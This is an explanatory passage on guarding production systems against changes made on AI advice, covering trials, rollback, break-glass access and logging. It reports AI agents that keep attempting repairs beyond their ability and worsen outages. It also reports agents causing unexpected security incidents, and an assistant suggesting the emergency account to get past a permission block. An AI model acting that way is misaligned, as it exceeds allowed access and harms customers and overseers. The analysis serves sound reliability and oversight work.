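Skipping the trial is risky even when a change looks safe. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a change to how YouTube stored temporary copies of data. Staff were fairly sure the change was harmless and released it everywhere, but it crippled the service for 13 minutes.

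But a small trial can miss a fault. If the shop takes 600 orders an hour at night, four servers handle about one checkout in five minutes. The formula for the chance that a sample of audits finds a failure also applies to checkouts. If the new setting broke 30% of them, a five-minute trial would have only a 30% chance of showing a failure. Running the trial for an hour would raise the chance to about 99%, and using 20% of the servers for five minutes would raise it to 97%. To get a more reliable trial during an outage, the company has to accept either a slower repair or a larger blast radius.

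Other faults stay hidden until particular conditions occur. After its June 2025 outage, Google Cloud said that enabling the new feature gradually would have exposed the problem in its test environment. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questioned this, because the fault did not appear in production until two weeks after the release.

Automatic reversal can also fail. Mytton's *How reliable is Google Cloud?* describes an older outage in which the trial revealed the problem, but a separate software bug kept the system from stopping the rollout. A company should therefore test the reversal from time to time, for example with a harmless change designed to fail.

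### Google's Zero Touch Production

Google applies these ideas across its production systems in a project called Zero Touch Production. The project requires every change to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by staff through an audited emergency route. Engineers mostly reach production through "safe proxies", programs that stand between them and the servers.

To stop a program on Google's servers, for instance, an engineer sends the usual command through a program called Tool Proxy. The proxy logs the request and checks that she belongs to a permitted group. For a sensitive command, it also waits for approval from someone in a second group. It then runs the command and returns the output. Engineers can connect to the servers directly only in emergencies. The proxy passes on the engineer's identity instead of running requests under a powerful role of its own, so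 it avoids the mixed authority that caused the trouble at Tymshare.

A proxy alone does not limit what a command can do. Google's published example lets administrators run one tool with any options if someone approves. This is close to an open command line with a reviewer, and reviewers often miss problems.

Software checks protect production systems without relying on a reviewer. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, describes a check that refuses to stop a service while customers are still using it. Another keeps separate systems from rebooting much of the company's equipment at once, and would also guard against two engineers restarting different replicas at the same moment. The talk's examples of human error include mistyping a name and pasting the wrong command, but these checks work equally well when an engineer runs the command she intended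 to run.

#### The 13% estimate

Google estimates that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, staff defined which outages were in scope, applied those criteria to a sample of incident reports and extrapolated to the rest. The estimate relies on hindsight and comes from the company that built the system.

The talk predates today's AI assistants, so its estimate is weak evidence about actions taken on AI advice. The share might be larger now if more engineers make changes they don't fully understand. Even at 13%, Czapiński and Wolafka judged that the savings were much larger than the cost of adopting the system.

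They also calculated how the risk grows with the number of people who hold dangerous access. If each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has a 1.4% chance of at least one, and a group of 1,400 has a 75% chance. The 0.1% is an assumption. The calculation also treats mistakes as independent, but engineers who share an assistant may all receive the same wrong answer, so their mistakes could cluster.

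Google acknowledges that proxies cost money to run, can fail and can contain mistakes in their own access rules. Engineers may also resent them, which is one reason Google keeps a way to override the proxies in emergencies.

### Undoing a failed repair

Undoing a change to one setting is easy, but a repair often takes several steps. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that repair cloud services under the rule that a failed repair must not leave the service worse than before. A tool that runs a person's commands could follow the same rule.

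The system measures how bad a fault is with a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the service. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity has risen or the service has crashed, it undoes the changes; otherwise it keeps them. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. Since every repair ends at or below the severity it started from, a series of repairs can't end above the original level.

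This guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, each repair has a limited length, and the undo restores the earlier state exactly. To support the last assumption, STRATUS blocks actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that a perfect undo is difficult in practice, particularly for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems.

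The guarantee also applies only once a repair has finished, so customers would still experience the temporary rise from 12 to 18. The severity score includes only what the company monitors. Deleting the standby marker would have cleared the night engineer's disk alert and probably not set off another, because the standby was already offline. By the score alone, her repair would have counted as a success. Refusing actions that have no undo would have stopped it.

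Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud faults. With GPT-4o, it solved nine of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, compared with six for the next-best system. It solved 50% of the 18 problems in ITBench, compared with about 9% for the other system tested. The ITBench result is less impressive than it looks because, in eight problems, restarting the failed programs happened to remove the planted fault. Restarting would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

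The models date from 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparison with and without undo will probably remain useful for longer. In AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved only two of the 13 problems in a single attempt, and three when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt. Undoing failed attempts made the system more effective as well as safer, probably because a failed repair left in place made the problem harder for the next attempt.

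### Actions that can't be undone

Some harm remains even if a tool restores the earlier state perfectly, so a company has to sort its operations by the harm that would remain after reversing them.

| Action | Harm that reversal can't remove | Limit to build into the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a server or change a setting | A short interruption | Trial on a few servers, automatic reversal |
| Delete data | Loss of anything without a copy | Delayed deletion, separate backups |
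| Disclose data | Whatever people have read or copied | Cap on the number of records or new readers |
| Send a payment | Money that the recipient won't return | Cap on each payment and on the daily total |

Google long managed reliability with error budgets, which set how much a service may fail. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google staff explain that this suited simple web services, but that some losses in its current products must never happen. Even a trial on 2% of customers would expose too many people to such losses.

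With delayed deletion, the tool hides the data at once and erases it a week later, so anyone who notices the mistake before then can get it back. But hidden data still takes up space, so this delay would not have helped the night engineer. When a disk is full, the tool should enlarge it or move the data elsewhere. Backups help only if the account that can delete a database can't also delete its backups. Even then, restoring an hourly backup could lose up to an hour of orders.

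Disclosure is harder to deal with. Meta could close the access its employee had opened, but it could not take back what colleagues had already read. A limit therefore has to be in place before anyone reads the data. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google's proxies restrict how fast staff can read user data, which prevents bulk copying.

Payments need a limit on the total as well as on each transfer. With only a €500 cap per payment, someone following a mistaken instruction could still send €20,000 in 40 payments. A daily cap of €2,000 would limit the loss to that amount per day. Larger legitimate payments could go to a second approver.

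The company should sort actions by their effects, not by the type of command. Changing a setting is normally reversible, but shortening how long a database keeps its records can delete data just as a delete command would.

### Confining the advice

A company can also restrict the advice itself by having the assistant choose from procedures that specialists have reviewed instead of writing commands from scratch. The framework for security queries that De La Cruz and colleagues published in May 2026 shows how this might work. In their example, an analyst receives an alert about a suspicious scheduled task, selects the case and a time period, and describes what she suspects. The AI drafts a plan. The system then finds the approved template for scheduled tasks, fills in the permitted values, and checks the query before running it.

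Each template has an owner, tests and a version history. The record of a blocked query helps managers see whether the analyst asked for too much or needed a template the library lacks. De La Cruz and colleagues set targets for such a system, including blocking every unsafe request in a planted set, but they have no results yet.

At the shop, the assistant might be limited to offering two procedures for a full disk, one that lists what is using the space and one that enlarges the disk. It could still pick the wrong procedure or the wrong database. Zhao and colleagues report some evidence that procedures also improve the advice. In tests, a system that followed standard procedures located 64.0% of planted faults, compared with 35.5% for one that searched freely.

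Reviewed procedures also go out of date, as the wiki page at Amazon did. Zhao and colleagues recommend storing each one with its owner's name, the software versions it applies to, the date someone last validated it and the conditions it assumes. The assistant could then withhold a procedure once the system it describes has changed.

#### A runbook study at Amazon Web Services

Teams can keep procedures current by having an AI look for gaps after each incident. D'Antonio and Xie (2025) tried this with eight operators who supported a data reporting service at AWS, as described in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*. The team kept a runbook, a collection of instructions for diagnosing and fixing known problems.

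The study had two planned eight-week phases, although the second ran for nine weeks. In the first, an AI read each new ticket, consulted the runbook and sources such as logs, and posted an assessment, usually within about 36 seconds. In the second, another agent also compared the runbook with how operators had resolved each ticket and suggested edits to the runbook. People made all the decisions in both phases.

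| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average days to resolve an automatic alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer's ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Runbook edits | 28 | 21 |
| Edits per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

D'Antonio and Xie describe a downward trend in resolution times, and the time to resolve alarms in the first phase fell from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 in the eighth. But the averages in the table, calculated from their weekly figures, rose in the second phase. Edits per ticket fell by more than half when the AI began suggesting them. The operators may have been busier, or the runbook may have had fewer gaps left. Without a control group or figures from before the study, the data can't show which explanation is right.

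The operators liked the system, but D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that their measurements are not conclusive. They did not measure how often operators followed bad advice, so the study gives no basis for widening anyone's permissions. It does support keeping a person in charge of the runbook. The AI once proposed checking a log file that didn't exist, and a reviewer rejected the step. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting the agent read its own earlier feedback, because one mistake can then lead to more bad advice. They have not yet built a way to find outdated instructions.

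### How much of this has been tested

Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services, and classified each by what it did in tests. Fourteen only gave advice or analysis, and six could also choose what to investigate but could not change anything. Most of these systems therefore depend on a person to carry out whatever they recommend.

Only two systems, STRATUS and Nissist, could make changes. Nissist runs the troubleshooting guide steps that its software supports and passes the rest to an engineer. The evidence for Nissist comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Neither system has been tested in a controlled comparison in live production.

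None of the 22 systems worked at the level in between, where a person approves a prepared action that has a preview and a rollback. That level comes closest to giving the night engineer both restricted tools and an assistant. Companies have used previews, trials and reversals for years, but the survey found no test of them combined with AI advice in this way.

The best production evidence comes from Narya, an older system that predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines. Its developers measured its results over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of that evidence to Narya's narrow set of actions and its safety conditions. They expect progress to come from many such narrow permissions rather than from broader command-line access.

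### Should agents make the repairs?

If operations are safe enough for an engineer to run without fully understanding them, a company might let an AI agent run them without waking the engineer. Tane (2026) argues for this in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*. He wants agents to investigate every alert, fix what they can and call a person only for something "genuinely novel". He thinks most alerts need someone to read the data and decide that nothing is seriously wrong, which an agent can do. Companies also set their alerts to avoid overloading staff, so agents could follow up many weak signals that staff now ignore, such as a 3% rise in response times.

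Tane's plan would reduce the number of people who need permission to change production. But he also wants many fixes to arrive as proposed code changes, with evidence attached, for an engineer to accept or reject. The engineer would then judge each fix by evidence that the agent proposing it had selected. Tane has a commercial interest in the idea because he is building a company based on it.

Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to resolve many incidents, but he fears that one day an agent will meet a failure it can't handle, try to repair it anyway and make it worse. People would join only after several failed attempts. They would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. This scenario is a prediction, though he points to a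 talk by OpenAI about agents that behaved in ways nobody expected and caused security incidents.

The two disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognize a novel failure before it acts. Current evidence gives some support to Hochstein. In one 2026 benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, AI systems named the right service in 76.0% of cases but the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) praises Claude's reading of logs but warns that it still struggles to tell causes from correlations. Anthropic does use Claude as a first responder for failures in building and testing software (Anthropic, *Claude on call*), but mistakes there are more likely to delay developers than to harm customers.

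Restricted operations would make Hochstein's scenario less likely. An agent that could run only reversible operations would have to undo a failed repair, and the system could call a person after the first failure. STRATUS allowed up to nine retries and used at least five in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab repair problems, which would be very late to call a person. The rule that only one agent can make changes at a time should also cover people, so that an engineer who takes over can lock the agents out. These measures would not help if the monitoring misses the harm or an undo fails.

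Tane suggests starting with read-only access. An agent would investigate the company's noisiest alert for two weeks, and engineers would count how often they reached a conclusion that the agent had missed. This trial is safe and easy to run, but he describes the noisiest alert as one that everyone dismisses without reading, so success would be little evidence of how the agent handles rare failures. A harder test would replay past incidents that took specialists hours to solve, and count how often the agent asked for help before it tried to change anything.

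## Emergency access and the record it leaves

Restricted tools sometimes lack the operation needed to fix an unfamiliar fault, and the people who could approve an exception may be asleep. Organizations therefore keep break-glass access, which lets staff override the normal limits without waiting for approval. The name comes from the glass pane that people break to reach a fire alarm.

### From hospitals to production systems

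A doctor who can't open an unconscious patient's record may not find out about a dangerous allergy in time. The Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper from medical equipment makers' associations, describes emergency access to devices that collect medical data and systems that store it. Operators use this access when the normal identity check fails or they can't complete it. One common arrangement is an account set up beforehand, with its password in a sealed envelope, so that a broken seal shows someone has used it.

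Hospitals also use break-glass for staff whom the system recognizes but does not authorize. The American Medical Association explains that a user must enter extra authentication details and a specific reason before opening a specially restricted chart. Security or compliance staff then monitor each access. Many hospital employees are also patients where they work, which raises the concern that colleagues will open their charts out of curiosity.

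Production systems need one override in case the night engineer can't log in because the login service is part of the outage, and another in case she can log in but her role doesn't allow the repair. In their chapter on least privilege, Barrett and colleagues describe a break-glass mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely. They advise companies to restrict it to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitor every use closely, and test it regularly.

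### From declaration to review

At the online shop, emergency access might work like this:

1. The night engineer declares an emergency, which opens an incident record that everyone on duty can see.
2. She states her reason and gives the number of the alert.
3. The system checks her identity again and grants the emergency permissions for 60 minutes.
4. It immediately alerts the security team and whoever is leading the response.
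5. It logs every command and its result in a place where she can't edit them.
6. After 60 minutes it removes the permissions. If she used a shared password, someone changes it.
7. The next working day, a colleague who took no part compares what she did with the reason she gave.

Staff can get emergency access without another person's approval, which ordinary temporary elevation requires. The company relies instead on staff knowing that someone will review what they did.

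*From Legislation to Practice*, a case study of genetic reports in a healthcare organization, gives some evidence that requiring staff to justify emergency access deters misuse. Staff without authorization could open a report in an emergency, but the system warned them that they would have to justify it afterwards. The user logs indicated that this feature kept more unauthorized people away from the reports. The researchers expected that, in time, only staff who really needed a report would open one.

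### When the exception becomes routine

The deterrent works only if emergency access is rare enough to review. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records and found that staff used exceptions to the normal access rules too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

The staff weren't necessarily snooping. A hospital can't always predict who will treat which patient, and if normal permissions don't cover ordinary work, staff will use the override. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, Røstad's doctoral thesis, notes that researchers had proposed many access models for healthcare but had published little about what healthcare requires of such models.

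Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for production systems, and the hospital evidence applies to them only in part. Hospital overrides mostly let people read records, whereas an engineer's override lets her change a live system. Engineers may also be able to predict more of their routine work than doctors. But they face similar pressure to use overrides, because a company that narrows its roles without building enough restricted operations gives staff a reason to declare emergencies.

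Routine use of emergency access overwhelms the people who review it. Suppose the shop has three real emergencies a month and each takes half an hour to review, or 90 minutes in all. If engineers also used emergency access for 60 ordinary repairs, the reviewer would need another 30 hours and would probably start closing records unread. Swedish care providers are legally required to follow up their access logs systematically, according to *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from IMY, the country's privacy authority, but they still have to find staff to do it.

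A company should compare the number of emergency grants with the number of real outages. If the same repair keeps appearing in the emergency log, the company should build a restricted operation for it.

### Honest mistakes in an emergency

Review works best against people who know they are doing something wrong. An employee who wants to read a colleague's genetic report has to invent a reason and risk getting caught. The night engineer has a real emergency and believes the advice she is following, so a later review gives her no reason to stop. It may make her check the advice more carefully, but she has little time to do so.

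In an emergency, engineers have broad access and little time, and they face faults that staff haven't seen before, since familiar faults usually have a prepared procedure. They are most likely to ask an assistant for help in these conditions, which are also when they have the most trouble judging its answer. The assistant may also be less reliable than usual. Palcuie warns that Claude struggles to tell causes from correlations, and this matters more in an outage, when many measurements change at once and most of the changes are symptoms.

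If an engineer's ordinary role doesn't permit a command and she pastes the error message into an assistant, the assistant may recommend using the emergency account, since that is an obvious way to get the command to run.

The alert in step four offers some protection if the person leading the response watches the commands as they run. But that person is usually busy with the outage, and a single harmful command finishes before anyone can object. Emergency access therefore needs limits on what it permits as well as a record of its use.

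### One outage under two designs

Suppose the shop puts each paid order in a queue, and a program called the order processor passes the orders to the warehouse. At 02:00 a new release introduces a bug that stops the processor. The shop takes 600 orders an hour at night, so by 02:40 the queue has reached its limit of 400 and the shop stops accepting orders. The engineer declares an emergency. The assistant tells her that the queue is full of old entries that the warehouse already has, and suggests emptying it.

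If emergency access makes her a full administrator, she empties the queue at 02:45. The shop accepts orders again and the alert clears, so the repair looks successful. But 400 customers have paid for orders that will never reach the warehouse, and the bug is still there, so the queue fills again by 03:25.

Alternatively, emergency access limited to restoring service lets her restart programs, undo recent releases and move traffic between servers, but she needs a second person's approval to delete data or change permissions. When she tries to empty the queue, the system blocks the command and alerts an approver. While she waits, she looks through the repairs she can make, notices the 02:00 release and undoes it. The processor starts again at 02:50 and works through the 400 orders.

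She might not have noticed the release, and the approver might also have believed the assistant. But the limit at least prevents her from losing the orders on her own, and the repairs she can still make do much less damage if they are wrong.

#### When the limit blocks the right repair

Now suppose the release was fine, but one order contains a character the processor can't read, so the processor crashes whenever it reaches that order. The assistant correctly suggests deleting the order. An engineer with full administrator rights would have the shop working at 02:45. Under the limited design, the engineer has to wake an approver, which takes 20 minutes. The shop turns away another 200 orders before it reopens at 03:05.

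The choice between the designs depends on how often a suggested deletion is wrong and how bad each outcome is. Requiring approval is worthwhile if:

p × c × 400 × k > (1 − p) × 200

Here p is the share of suggested deletions that are wrong, c is the share of those wrong deletions that the approver refuses, and k is the number of turned-away orders that are as bad as one lost paid order. The formula assumes that the engineer quickly finds the right repair after a refusal.

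| Cost of losing a paid order (k) | Approver's catch rate (c) | Approval is worthwhile if more than this share of suggested deletions is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turned-away order | 100% | 33% |
| 20 turned-away orders | 100% | 2.4% |
| 20 turned-away orders | 50% | 4.8% |

A high value of k is reasonable because customers who pay and receive nothing will want refunds and may not return, while those the shop turns away may come back in the morning. Advice about an unfamiliar outage is also probably wrong more often than the 2% assumed earlier for everyday suggestions. Even so, the case for approval is not overwhelming, particularly if approvers often miss bad advice.

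The shop could avoid most of this trade-off by letting the emergency role move orders from the queue into separate storage. The engineer could then set aside the unreadable order at 02:45 without anyone's approval. If she wrongly moved the whole queue, the 400 orders would be late but not lost.

Changes to permissions need more caution because they can outlast the emergency. Suppose the release had removed the processor's permission to read the queue, and the assistant suggested making the processor an administrator. Checkout would recover, but the 60-minute limit applies only to the engineer's own permissions, so the processor would still be an administrator the next day. The shop could let her restore the permissions the processor had before the release, and require a second person for anything broader. When her access expires, the system should also show the reviewer every permission she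 changed.

The limited design still needs a last resort in case no approver answers. After ten minutes, for example, the system could offer full access and call the head of engineering. If the access system is down, it can't request approval, so the database has to enforce the limit. The sealed envelope could contain the password for a database account that can't delete orders.

### What the log should hold

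In the first version of the outage, an ordinary log would show that the engineer declared an emergency because the queue was full, and that she emptied it at 02:45. It would not show why she thought this was safe. A more useful log would also record the advice and what she did with it.

| What to record | Entry for the emptied queue | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Question and advice | She reported a full queue, and the assistant said the entries were old | What she knew when she acted |
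| Model and sources | Model version, and a warehouse guide from before the queue was redesigned | Who else may have received the same bad advice |
| Changes to the suggestion | None | Whether she or the assistant introduced the mistake |
| Checks | She counted the entries but did not compare them with the warehouse's records | Which check would have exposed the mistake |

The software that runs the assistant should record which pages the assistant retrieved, because the model's account of its sources may be wrong, particularly if it misread them. Amazon traced one mistake to an outdated wiki page, and a log of sources could then have shown which other engineers had received advice based on that page.

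A company's own assistant can automatically save the conversation, the model version and the sources. Software can compare the suggested command with the one the engineer ran. The log will also show some of her checks as read-only queries. The reviewer has to ask her about the rest, preferably the next day, because people who know how a repair turned out tend to remember their reasoning differently.

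A record of emergency access can help prevent a second mistake, though not the first. Records of successful repairs would also let reviewers count the times AI advice was good, which they can't do from incident reports.

### The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" label

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, tried a much simpler record of AI assistance. Contributors send proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who review them. In early 2026 the project began asking contributors to label patches that an AI tool had helped to write. One official example was:

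`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

It names an AI tool, the model version and two programs for analyzing code. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled on the project's mailing list that the developers wanted this much detail so they could find the patches a model had influenced. They could then do so if a court ruled against the model on copyright grounds, or if it turned out to tend to produce particular security flaws. Corbet could not guess whether either use would ever matter.

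The developer Christian Brauner objected that the label gave AI companies free advertising and readers little useful information. In July he proposed a shorter version, which Corbet circulated for comment, and by September *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, called for only "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). This made the label less useful for tracing faults, because it no longer showed which patches a particular model had influenced.

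It also left reviewers without the information they most wanted. David Hildenbrand (2026), a maintainer, wrote on the list that he couldn't tell from the label how a contributor had used AI, or from its absence whether they had used it at all. Another developer suggested adding terms such as "design", "codegen" and "tests". A message that Brauner (2026) answered went further and gave a scale from translating the description of a patch to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". That last category would be the most valuable in an emergency log, but staff would probably choose it least often.

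#### Why the kernel dropped it

Most contributors did not use the label. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), it appeared on 1,884 of 18,533 changes during version 7.3 development, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used AI. If 90% of changes also involved AI, only about one in nine of those carried the label. The guess may be far off, but the gap is large enough that a missing label was very weak evidence that a change was made without AI.

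Some contributors had never read the rule. Others ignored it on purpose, partly because they feared a backlash against people who use AI. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads the project, thought many were ashamed to admit using AI. Even when contributors complied, the record could be lost, because at least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting patches.

In July Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted to keep the label. He wrote in the mailing-list discussion that if he suspected someone had left it out, he could ask them, and if they lied, "that's on them". Another developer pointed out that people could deny using AI and there would be no definite proof. Kroah-Hartman later supported removing the rule, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

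The maintainers agreed on October 8 to drop the label requirement, and the online Linux kernel documentation no longer includes it. They still want to know how contributors made a patch, and suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. In *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critic on the blog LPAR objected that nobody would be able to tell whether AI-generated code had caused a serious defect. That is a real loss in principle, but so few contributors used the label that it could not have been a reliable way to tell.

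The kernel developers now rely more on checks that don't depend on contributors being honest about using AI. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that runs several AI models on each patch. The documentation also tells AI-assisted contributors who fix bugs to state what they could not build or test. This is more useful to a reviewer than an AI label because it identifies what still needs checking.

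A company's automatic log avoids most of these problems, except when engineers use an assistant on their phones. An engineer whose repair has just caused an outage has more reason than a kernel contributor to hide that they used one.

### Privacy

A log of advice contains more sensitive material than a list of commands does. During an outage, engineers paste in error messages that may include customers' names or passwords. They also ask basic questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. If managers could browse these conversations, staff would have another reason to switch to their phones.

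The shop could save conversations with the AI only while emergency access is active, and let the engineer add any earlier messages that led her to declare the emergency. Software could remove passwords before saving them, although it would miss some. Only the people reviewing the incident should be able to open the conversation, and the system should log each time they do. After 90 days, the shop could delete the full text and keep the model version, the sources and the list of checks. This would reduce what a leak could expose, but the shop would lose some evidence about faults that develop slowly.

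### Who takes the blame

A detailed record can be used against the person it describes. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which an automated system fails and people blame the nearest human, who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

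An ordinary access log encourages this by leaving out the advice. Amazon's "user error" statements had a similar emphasis, although Amazon also admitted to weak access controls. An advice log is fuller, but a manager could still use it selectively, for instance by pointing out that the engineer failed to check the warehouse's records.

The Linux kernel's rules make the human contributor fully responsible for AI-generated code, and an AI agent may not add the line that certifies a patch. Torvalds argued that what matters is whether contributors understand their code, whatever tools they use. This standard is fair to people who can take a week to study a patch or decide not to send it, and whose work maintainers review before it reaches users. The night engineer had only minutes, had to respond to the outage, and worked alone with an assistant her employer had given her.

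The engineer still had some control, because she could have compared a few entries with the warehouse's records before emptying the queue. Treating her as blameless would ignore that, and might make the next engineer less careful. But the company decided to put one person on duty, leave the old guide where the assistant could find it, and let emergency access include deletion. The incident record should also state who set the emergency role's permissions and when someone last reviewed them.
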